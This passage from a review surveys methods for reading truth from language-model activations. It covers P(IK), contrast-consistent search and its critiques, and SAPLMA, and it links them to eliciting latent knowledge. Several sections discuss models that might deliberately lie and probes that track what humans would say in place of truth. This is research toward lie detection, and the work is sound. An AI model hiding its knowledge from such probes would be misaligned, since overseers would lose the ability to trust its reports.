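A chatbot that answers trivia from memory has no source text either. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) built something much closer to a truth probe, a year before the ELK report. BlenderBot, the 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook chatbot they worked with, answered only 4.8% of their test questions correctly but often sounded confident. They wanted its expressed confidence to match its chance of being right.

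They gave BlenderBot 50,000 trivia questions and labelled each response correct if it contained an accepted answer. They then trained a small nonlinear network, which they called a calibrator, to predict the label from BlenderBot's hidden states for the question and the response. A second system used the prediction to rewrite the response to sound more or less certain. Among the answers that people judged to sound confident, the share that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793.

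It is doubtful that the calibrator detected anything about BlenderBot's knowledge. Its average error, measured as negative log-likelihood, was 0.165, where lower is better. Always predicting a 4.8% chance of success would score about 0.19. BERT, which Mielke and colleagues trained on the same task using only the words, scored 0.164, so the hidden states added no measurable information beyond the text. Some kinds of question are harder than others, and the team found that questions beginning with "Who" or "Which" tended to get wrong answers.

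### P(True): judging a proposed answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* at Anthropic, an AI company that does its own alignment research. They tested two kinds of self-assessment in language models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters.

In the first method, called P(True), a model answers a question. The researchers then show it the question again with its answer and the options (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to option A. The method uses only the model's output probabilities and requires no probe or extra training.

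With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities didn't match how often the answers were correct. Twenty examples largely fixed the calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers were much more likely to be correct when P(True) was above 50%. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, presumably because the mistakes were more obvious.

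Kadavath and colleagues also tried the two signals from translation research, the model's average confidence in its answer and the variety of its answers to the same question. Both helped on trivia, but on programming problems variety became a worse guide to correctness as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct.

### P(IK): predicting success from the question

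The second measure, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, estimated from the question alone. To compute it, Kadavath and colleagues added a "value head", an extra output that converts the model's final activation at the last token of the question into a probability.

The labels came from the model's own record. For each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, the model wrote 30 answers, sampled at random according to its own probabilities, and a program compared each with the accepted answers. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". For a question with k correct answers, training minimises

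−k log p − (30 − k) log(1 − p)

This is smallest at p = k/30, so the head learns to predict the model's success rate, here 67%. A success rate isn't quite the same as knowledge. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 could score about 75% by picking numbers at random.

The researchers trained every weight in the model along with the new head, so the model could form new features for the task, whereas a probe leaves the model frozen. Hewitt and Liang's concern about powerful probes applies much more strongly here, because the part that learns has up to 52 billion parameters. A good P(IK) score shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not that its activations already contained the prediction before this training.

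To find out whether P(IK) worked only on trivia, Kadavath and colleagues tested the largest model on four other kinds of task. They then trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python, and kept the maths word problems for testing only. For the AUROC, the positives are the questions that the model usually gets right.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
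|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone carried over very well to arithmetic but only weakly to the other three tasks. The probabilities carried over worse than the ranking. On missing words, P(IK) was so consistently low that its average squared error was 0.431, whereas always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25.

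P(IK) changed sensibly when the prompt included new information. It was 18% for a question about which state had founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had included no such articles. On maths problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than bad ones, and irrelevant hints lowered it.

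As with Mielke's calibrator, P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On the questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those that only B answered correctly, B's was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. The model that answered correctly thus had an average P(IK) about 6 percentage points higher than the other's. In a second test, they trained each model to predict which questions the other answered correctly. For A's answers, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For B's answers, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. Most of what P(IK) measured was therefore common to both models. There is some evidence for self-knowledge, but it is weak.

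### An alignment paper with other roots

Kadavath and colleagues published in July 2022, seven months after the ELK report. They take no method from the report and cite it once, in their review of related work, where they contrast research on truthfulness, meaning accuracy about the world, with self-knowledge and with eliciting latent knowledge. They consider Mielke's work, which came from chatbot research and predates ELK, perhaps the most similar to their own. But they thank Paul Christiano, the ELK report's first author, for helpful discussions, so he may have influenced the project in ways the paper doesn't record.

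"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" gives honesty as the reason for the work. It uses the word broadly, following an earlier Anthropic paper, to cover truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and the absence of deception. The researchers wanted to see how honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones, partly because future systems may "have some knowledge or insight that humans lack". This concern is very close to ARC's problem. But Anthropic had its own programme on honesty and an older literature on calibration to draw on, so the similarity is weak evidence that ELK led to the paper.

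These experiments also did not cover the cases for which ARC wanted a solution. Kadavath and colleagues graded every answer against what people accept as correct, and they acknowledged that their analysis could not separate the truth from what humans say. They left out models that deceive on purpose, and warned that deception could undo the trends they had found.

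## Contrast-consistent search, the 2022 method that cited ELK

The probes described so far all learned from labels. In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which looked for a truth direction without using labels. The paper is the clearest link between ELK and probing, because it cites the ELK report for a problem much like its own and its solution is a linear probe.

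Contrast-consistent search (CCS) avoids labels for much the same reason that ARC wanted to avoid them. A model that learns to imitate people will repeat their mistakes, and a model that learns to please human raters may write falsehoods that the raters can't detect. Labels from the same people would not fix this, so CCS instead uses the logical rule that the answer to a clear-cut question cannot be both yes and no.

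### How CCS finds a direction

CCS turns yes-no questions into contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true, but the method has no information about which. Burns and colleagues ran both texts through the model and saved the activation at the last token of each.

These activations differ in two obvious ways: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the final word, Burns and colleagues averaged the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracted the average from each one, then did the same for the "No" texts. In the following invented example, the first coordinate depends on the final word and the second on truth.

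| Text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−4, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (4, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (−4, 1) | (0, 1) |

The "Yes" texts average (4, 0) and the "No" texts (−4, 0), so subtracting each group's average leaves only truth. This depends on the questions having a mixture of right answers. If the right answer to every question were "Yes", the "Yes" texts would average (4, 1), and subtracting that would remove truth as well.

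A linear probe with a sigmoid then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Suppose p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2. They should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, so the total loss is 0.05. Because the two probabilities imply slightly different chances of "Yes", CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

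| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two rows show why Burns and colleagues used both losses. A probe that always gives 0.5 is perfectly consistent, and one that always gives 0 has no confidence loss, but neither answers any questions. The probes in the first two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so CCS can sort texts into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is true.

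### Accuracy with and without labels

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with about nine phrasings of each task. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive, choosing the more likely ending of a story and answering questions about a passage. "Truth" in these tests therefore meant the correct answer to the task, which was only sometimes a fact about the world.

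They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model a question and taking the answer to which it assigned the higher probability. Because models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, they calibrated this baseline by moving the cut-off until half the predictions fell on each side. They used a labelled probe as a ceiling, a logistic regression trained on both activations of each pair.

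| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

T0 had been trained on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples, so leaving it out of the averages was fair. With T0 included, CCS would lead by 1.2 points instead of 4.0. More than half of the 4-point lead comes from one model, T5. CCS was less sensitive to the phrasing of the task. Its standard deviation across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot.

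Many researchers were surprised that a method without labels worked at all. But CCS closed only about a quarter of the gap in accuracy between asking the model and training a probe on labels. Some of the remaining gap may have little to do with truth, because labels also teach a probe what the task is, such as what counts as a positive or negative review in a particular dataset. Still, logistic regression would have worked much better for anyone who had labels.

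Other tests suggested that CCS found more than the model's own answer. When Burns and colleagues trained it only on Amazon product reviews, it averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, about the same as when they trained it on each dataset separately. They also gave reviews to DeBERTa in a format that made its output uninformative. Answers read from that output were 71.6% accurate, while CCS was 93.7% accurate.

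### The misleading prefix

The experiment closest to lie detection put a series of absurd questions and answers before each task, including claims that people in the United States live for 10 years and that telescopes work by beams from the eye. A model that imitates the text it has just read should then give more wrong answers, even if it represents the right ones.

The prefix had a large effect only on UnifiedQA, whose calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it seemed to recover correct answers that the model did not give. The prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual, since Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that correct answers in it had a similar effect to incorrect ones. Their appendix also has some evidence of imitation. The prefix contained several numbers, and UnifiedQA began to favour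 numbers even when the task was to judge a film review, which seems closer to confusion than to deliberate falsehood.

CCS resisted the prefix when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder. When it used the decoder's activations instead, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the accuracy of the model's own answers.

Burns and colleagues, whose paper cites ELK, described what is now the goal of AI lie detectors, but as a hope for later research. They did not claim to have built one. They said they knew of no way to test CCS on models that actively lie, and that "lie detection" would be a good stress test if someone developed a way to run it. They also imagined a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by deceiving each other, and suggested that CCS might show when the model was lying.

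### What the paper took from ELK

Burns and colleagues discuss the ELK report in their review of related work, not in the paper's opening argument, which relies on other research about truthful AI. They write that ELK, like their own problem, is about eliciting knowledge that humans cannot evaluate, but they describe ELK as "a worst-case theoretical problem" and theirs as "an empirical problem that we can make progress on using current models". They thank Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for discussions about the longer-term impacts of the work, and Jared Kaplan for suggesting experiments early on.

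Burns discussed the connection to ELK more fully in a companion post about how CCS might fit into a wider plan for alignment. He considered the two problems similar, but was willing to rely on regularities that real networks happen to have, even if ARC's "breaker" could imagine a network without them. He also guessed that current models might represent only what a human would call true. If so, CCS could pass every test in the paper by finding what ARC called a human simulator.

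ELK is much less evident in the method, and Burns and colleagues credit the closest techniques to other research. For the idea of using consistency, they cite two 2022 prompting methods, by Jung's and Zhou's groups, that apply it to a model's outputs. For a simpler version of CCS, they acknowledge a 2016 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found a gender direction in word embeddings by comparing pairs such as "she" and "he". They call their classifier a probe but don't cite Alain and Bengio, Hewitt and Liang, or Belinkov's review. ARC had also discussed consistency penalties, but Burns and colleagues cite its report for a version of the problem, not for the penalties.

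### How much the consistency loss contributes

The simpler version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair, after removing the averages. They used this direction as a truth direction because truth should be the main remaining difference. It scored 70.1% on average, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Another method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two clumps, scored 70.2%.

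Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that truth is a prominent feature of the activations. But as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) recount in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Scott Emmons argued in May 2023 that much of the method's success came from the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised methods, and that the consistency loss might matter little. Burns had begun with a PCA method and arrived at the new loss later.

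Farquhar and colleagues agreed with Emmons, and found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would. They add that PCA ignores consistency altogether, but this is not quite right. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show that it rewards consistency indirectly. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, each with an average of zero, and let E stand for the average over all pairs. PCA looks for the direction with the largest

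Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A pair at 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while a pair at 1 and 1 contributes 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. So once a researcher has built contrast pairs, a standard method already favours much the same directions as the CCS loss.

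In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each loss in turn and trained probes on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points.

| Dataset | Full CCS (%) | Confidence loss only (%) | Consistency loss only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
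| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency loss, which gave the method its name, was less important than the confidence loss. Schouten and Bloem explain that a probe can satisfy the consistency loss by using a direction along which all the activations are nearly the same, so that every probability is close to 0.5. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, and with contrast pairs one of these often corresponds to truth.

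Their results also show that PCA can't always replace CCS. When they took activations over the final full stop instead of the answer, PCA scored 51% on the cities and 53% on the Amazon reviews, while CCS typically scored 98% and 93%. Truth was only the second most variable direction in those activations. The CCS loss can therefore still help where another feature varies more than truth, although Emmons was right about the numbers in the original paper.

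### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, had hoped to use CCS in a deception detector. Their paper instead proves that the loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-no property h of the questions, for instance whether a question contains the word "cat", and write h = 1 if it does and h = 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with

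p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency loss is (h − h)² = 0, and the confidence loss is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has a perfect score, and since its averaged answer is h, it detects cats. The same holds for every possible way of dividing the questions into two groups. A second theorem shows that one can change any probe's answers at will without changing its loss. This theorem uses a corrected version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.

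These theorems do not show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. Farquhar and colleagues make this point, and add that what CCS finds therefore depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, none of which guarantees that it finds truth. They tested this with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, by adding the word "Banana" to the end of half their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%. PCA instead learned to detect which word had been added, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

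This is puzzling because both texts in a pair end with the same extra word. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the model represents combinations of features. For example, a direction could be positive for texts with "positive" and "Banana" or with "negative" and "Shed", and negative for the other two combinations. The two texts in each pair would then have opposite signs, as the loss requires. Because half the reviews have each word, the average along this direction would be zero, so subtracting the averages wouldn't remove it. The averaged answer would then depend only on whether the word was "Banana" or "Shed".

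Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried more natural distractions. In one prompt, a character called Alice gave a random opinion of each review, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is weaker evidence against the probes than it would otherwise be, because the prompt also said that everyone always copies Alice's answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may also have been checking only whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her answers about companies while doing well on other topics, but the other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the right answers.

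Laurito and colleagues repeated these tests on other models and usually found weaker effects. They could not reproduce the result about companies on any of the three models they tried. With Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion lowered CCS's average accuracy to 56%, but only a few probes learned to predict her view. The random words were as harmful as before.

They also proposed a remedy called cluster normalisation. It averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out truth but keep whatever the texts have in common. It then groups the pairs by these averages, so "Banana" pairs should end up in one group and "Shed" pairs in another. Within the "Banana" group, all the texts with "positive" have the same sign along the combined direction, so subtracting the group's average removes the distraction. On Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy in the random-word test from 53% to 77% for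 CCS and from 51% to 81% for PCA, compared with 94% for a labelled probe.

Cluster normalisation doesn't help distinguish what a model represents as true from what some character would believe, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. They asked Mistral-7B about common misconceptions, sometimes introducing the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. CCS scored 66% without the professor and 76% with him, and cluster normalisation made almost no difference. A probe trained with labels scored 81% under both prompts. The information was apparently equally available in both cases, but the researchers couldn't reliably find it without labels.

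Burns had expected CCS to find several truth-like features, but hoped that there would be few enough to list and check. One check would be to ask questions that no human can answer, on which a feature for human opinion should not clearly indicate true or false. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that there would be so few features, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and all of these beliefs can be consistent. ARC had anticipated this main theoretical objection a year before CCS existed, when it warned about reporters that merely appear consistent.

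### Where labels came back in

CCS trains without labels, but Burns and colleagues used test-set labels to decide which of its two groups was the true one, choosing whichever gave the higher accuracy. They disclosed this in one sentence of the paper. Under this rule, CCS could never score below 50%, while zero-shot prompting could. Pure guessing would average about 52% on a typical test set of 400 examples.

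The advantage is small for a probe that is right 80% of the time, but it makes near-chance results look better than they are. It may also affect the evidence for a general truth direction. If Burns and colleagues made the choice separately for each test set, as their description suggests, a direction that pointed to truth in one dataset and falsehood in another would have counted as a success in both. An appendix describes a way to avoid labels altogether, which they did not test. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false. The claim that both are true is therefore false, and the group the probe puts it in must be the false one.

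They also balanced the answers in every dataset, which requires knowing the answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail when one answer is much more common than the other. The invented cat example shows why, since subtracting the averages then removes some of the information about truth along with the information about the final word. A lie detector would often face this problem, because most of the statements it checks are presumably honest.

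### Unsupervised truth-finding by 2026

Later researchers fixed several of these faults. Schouten and Bloem replaced the training of CCS with a direct calculation, which finds the direction along which the two activations in a pair most nearly cancel when added, relative to how much the activations vary. It was about as accurate as CCS and did not depend on a random starting point.

The calculation also ranks the other directions, which can show why CCS fails on a dataset. On a test of cause and effect, CCS did barely better than guessing. In one question, the choices for the likely result of a host serving dinner were "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious." The top direction separated unpleasant answers from pleasant ones, and the next predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. A researcher could see two features in the data but would need other evidence to know which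 was truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also found several settings where CCS failed to learn truth.

EleutherAI's successor to CCS, VINC-S, required paraphrases of a statement to get the same answer and could also use labels where a researcher had them. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) similarly combined CCS with labels from an easy task. They compared this approach with plain CCS, PCA, combinations of several probes, and prompting methods in which a model learns from its own earlier answers. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

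They created three conditions that a real application would probably face. Some datasets contained a prominent feature other than truth, some had very few examples of one answer, and some included questions without a right answer. No method did reliably well on all three. Most methods sorted political claims by their political leaning, even though the prompt asked about truth. Detecting malicious computer commands was difficult even with balanced data, partly because the probes picked up features such as length. It often became harder as malicious examples grew rarer.

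For the third condition, Canavan and colleagues mixed school maths problems with political opinions, on which a good method should be unsure. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the maths, and one prompting method classed all the liberal answers as correct. This mixture is artificial, and some probes learned to tell maths from politics. But the researchers' main worry, which doesn't depend on the mixture, is that people may not notice when an unsupervised method fails, because they want such methods for cases where they have no labels.

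In late 2026, CCS was still a standard citation for the claim that models represent more than they output. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites both CCS and the ELK report for this claim, but proposes a training method rather than a probe. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also cites CCS, but uses a mean-difference direction from fifty labelled examples.

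## Supervised truth classifiers, from SAPLMA to the tests of 2026

CCS used no labels, which made it less accurate. In April 2023, four months after the CCS paper, Azaria and Mitchell presented a method that did use labels in the first version of *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*. They collected about 6,000 simple sentences labeled true or false, and trained a classifier to predict the labels from a model's activations. They called the method SAPLMA, for Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. Other researchers soon reused the sentences, some to show that such classifiers fail and some to build better ones.

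### A classifier for true sentences

Azaria and Mitchell wanted to catch hallucinations, which can arise because a model writes one token at a time and cannot take any back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", a plausible opening because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, it has few true ways to finish the sentence. But Azaria and Mitchell expected the activations to show that the finished sentence was false, because the truth of a sentence affects what is likely to follow. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for instance, a writer may well go on to call this an old misconception.

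*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) later gave this idea some support. In a one-layer toy transformer, a truth direction developed when true statements in the training text tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. In such text, tracking truth helped the model predict the next tokens.

The 6,084 sentences cover six topics: cities (1,458), companies (1,200), animals (1,008), chemical elements (930), inventions (876) and scientific facts (612). Azaria and Mitchell made the sentences for the first five topics from tables of facts. For example, they made the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" from the row for hydrogen, then made the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" by taking the number from another row. For the sixth topic, they asked ChatGPT for well-known scientific facts and their opposites.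 Two people checked these, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 that at least one checker questioned.

They ran each sentence through OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model with 32 layers, and saved the activation h over the final word. The classifier is a small network with three hidden layers:

a₁ = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

a₂ = ReLU(W₂a₁ + b₂)

a₃ = ReLU(W₃a₂ + b₃)

p = sigmoid(w·a₃ + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The lists shrink from 4,096 numbers in h to 256, 128 and 64, and p is the probability that the sentence is true. This network has about 1.1 million adjustable weights and learns from about 5,000 sentences, so Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes applies. Azaria and Mitchell's main safeguard was to train on five topics and test on the sixth, because memorising facts about cities should not help a classifier judge sentences about chemical elements. They also trained the network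 on shuffled labels, much as in a control task. Its accuracy on the training sentences was then 62.5%, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so it could not memorise whatever it was given.

The published paper added a second model, LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives the average accuracy on the held-out topics, where guessing scores about 50%.

| Layer (of 32) | OPT-6.7b (%) | LLaMA-2-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
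| 16 | 65.2 | 83.0 |
| 20 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| 24 | 68.9 | 76.2 |
| 28 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 71.1 |

Accuracy was lowest at the last layer, which Azaria and Mitchell thought mainly served to choose the next token. With LLaMA, accuracy was highest at the earliest layer they tried, so the real peak may be earlier. The same network trained on BERT's embeddings of the sentences averaged only 54%, which is good evidence that SAPLMA did not rely on wording alone. Accuracy also varied a lot by topic. With LLaMA, it was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training data contained less about the elements.

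The network could have been simpler. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe on other models and found that logistic regression and another linear method were the most accurate, while a nonlinear network did worse. Accuracy also peaked in the middle layers of these models.

Azaria and Mitchell also showed OPT a few sentences labelled true or false and asked it to judge the next one, which it did correctly 54% of the time. This makes the activations look far more informative than the model's answers, but OPT may just have been bad at this kind of prompt.

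A harder test used 245 sentences generated by OPT, 48.6% of which human judges rated true. The best classifier, on layer 28, had an accuracy of 64% and an AUROC of 0.76. It labelled too many sentences true, and raising its cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%. GPT-4, given only the text, was 84% accurate. Asking a stronger model was therefore a better way to catch OPT's errors, though it would not show what OPT represented internally.

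Despite the paper's title, none of these experiments involved lying. OPT was not instructed to mislead anyone and had no reason to, and the labels recorded whether each statement was true, not whether OPT represented it as true. SAPLMA detects false statements, and the paper proposes using it to mark or delete a chatbot's errors before a user sees them.

### What SAPLMA owed to CCS and ELK

The April version presents the work as a continuation of research on hallucination. It cites neither CCS nor the ELK report and, more surprisingly, none of the probing studies from linguistics or computer vision. CCS had been public for four months, so Azaria and Mitchell may have seen it without citing it. But every reason they give for the project comes from the problem of confident errors, and training a classifier on hidden layers was an obvious enough step for machine learning researchers.

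Azaria and Mitchell had added a comparison with CCS by the time they published the paper at a language-processing conference in December 2023. They objected that CCS needs two versions of each statement and training data from the same topic as the test, but Burns and colleagues had shown that a CCS probe trained on product reviews worked on other tasks. Azaria and Mitchell also wrote that CCS improved on asking the model directly by only about 4 percentage points, while SAPLMA improved by nearly 20. That comparison isn't fair, because the two gains come from different models and questions. The published version still doesn't cite the ELK report.

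SAPLMA is therefore some of the better evidence that truth probes would have appeared without ELK. It shares the central idea of CCS, that activations reveal whether a statement is true, but its problem and method came from other sources. The people who tested it next had much closer ties to AI safety.

### The failure on negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, named ELK as one application of a working lie detector and concluded that nobody had built one. Azaria and Mitchell shared their code and data with them. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge partial funding from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both pay for much of the research on AI safety.

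They rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA-30B, a larger model with 60 layers, and added 10,000 sentences about capitals. The classifier worked well on ordinary sentences from held-out topics. Then they negated some of the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A classifier that tracks truth should reverse its answers for these sentences.

| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts (%) | Negated facts (%) | Negated facts, with some negations in training (%) |
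|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing. The classifier was picking up something related to the content of the sentence, but it often gave the negated version the same answer as the original. Accuracy on negated sentences about companies was similar, at 43% to 56%. Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten training runs in each case, so an unlucky run doesn't explain the failure.

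For the last column, they trained on all the ordinary sentences, including the original versions of the test facts, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%, which they took as a sign that the original probes had not found truth at all. But the negated sentences made up only about 3% of the training data, with more than 16,000 sentences that had no added negation. This mixture is a weak test of whether a probe can learn to handle negation, and later experiments with a more even one had much better results.

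CCS did no better in their tests. It was 50% to 57% accurate on pairs made of a sentence and its negation, mostly because it learned to detect the negation.

### Properties that look like truth

Levinstein and Herrmann thought that more data would fix negation but leave a deeper difficulty. Researchers can only train a probe on sentences they can label with confidence, which rules out claims such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". On what remains, many properties coincide with truth. A probe could score just as well if it detected that a sentence was

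- true and free of negation,
- true and easy to verify online,
- true and commonly believed,
- true or asserted in textbooks, or
- believed by most Westerners.

Choosing better sentences can remove some of these, but if all of them were removed, no one could label the sentences. Labeling mistakes add to the problem, because a probe for common belief then fits the labels better than a probe for truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data, for example, included the statement that humans have five senses, which many people believe but which is not clearly true. ARC made almost exactly this argument about the human simulator.

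Another objection applies even to a probe that is always right. Levinstein and Herrmann imagined an investor whose uncle gives reliably bad advice about stocks. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. A probe can likewise turn information in the activations into good predictions that play no role in the model's behaviour. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann held that a pattern of activations represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. They considered it an open empirical question whether models have beliefs, and thought beliefs could well be useful for predicting text.

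### Better data and a causal test

Marks and Tegmark partly answered both objections in October 2023. Each of their datasets has one topic and one sentence pattern, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and most have a counterpart that adds "not" or replaces "larger" with "smaller". Other datasets join two statements with "and" or "or". This let them train a classifier on one kind of sentence and test it on a very different kind, instead of testing it across topics that all used the same plain style.

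Marks and Tegmark also had to separate truth from probability, since models learn to predict likely text and true sentences are often likely. For ordinary statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the country that most often follows "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. They made another dataset, called "likely", from text that states no facts and ends in either a very probable or a less probable word. Probes trained on it did well where true statements were also more probable, but worse than chance on some datasets where they weren't, so the truth probes were detecting more than probability.

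In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate at judging whether a Spanish word had a given English meaning. This is much stronger evidence for a general truth direction than SAPLMA's held-out topics were, because the two subjects share almost no vocabulary. The direction also seemed to become more general in larger models. In the 7B model, activations for sentences about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained "eighty". The 13B model separated true from false, but with opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller", and the two directions matched only in the 70B model.

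Their usual probe was the mean-difference direction d. For test sentences from the same dataset, they corrected its score to

d·(Σ⁻¹h)

where Σ records how the activations vary among true sentences and among false ones. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to variation that has nothing to do with truth. In the earlier example of Paris and the numbers, this turns the direction towards (1, −1), which is also where logistic regression ended up. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two methods agree exactly if there is unlimited data and true and false sentences vary in the same way. The correction is useful for sorting sentences, but they used the plain d to change the model's behaviour.

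They ran that experiment to meet the requirement that the model use the direction. The table compares the result already given for cities and the 13-billion-parameter model with their other attempts to make false translations look true. The scale is the same, with 1 meaning complete success.

| Training sentences | Logistic, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
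| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
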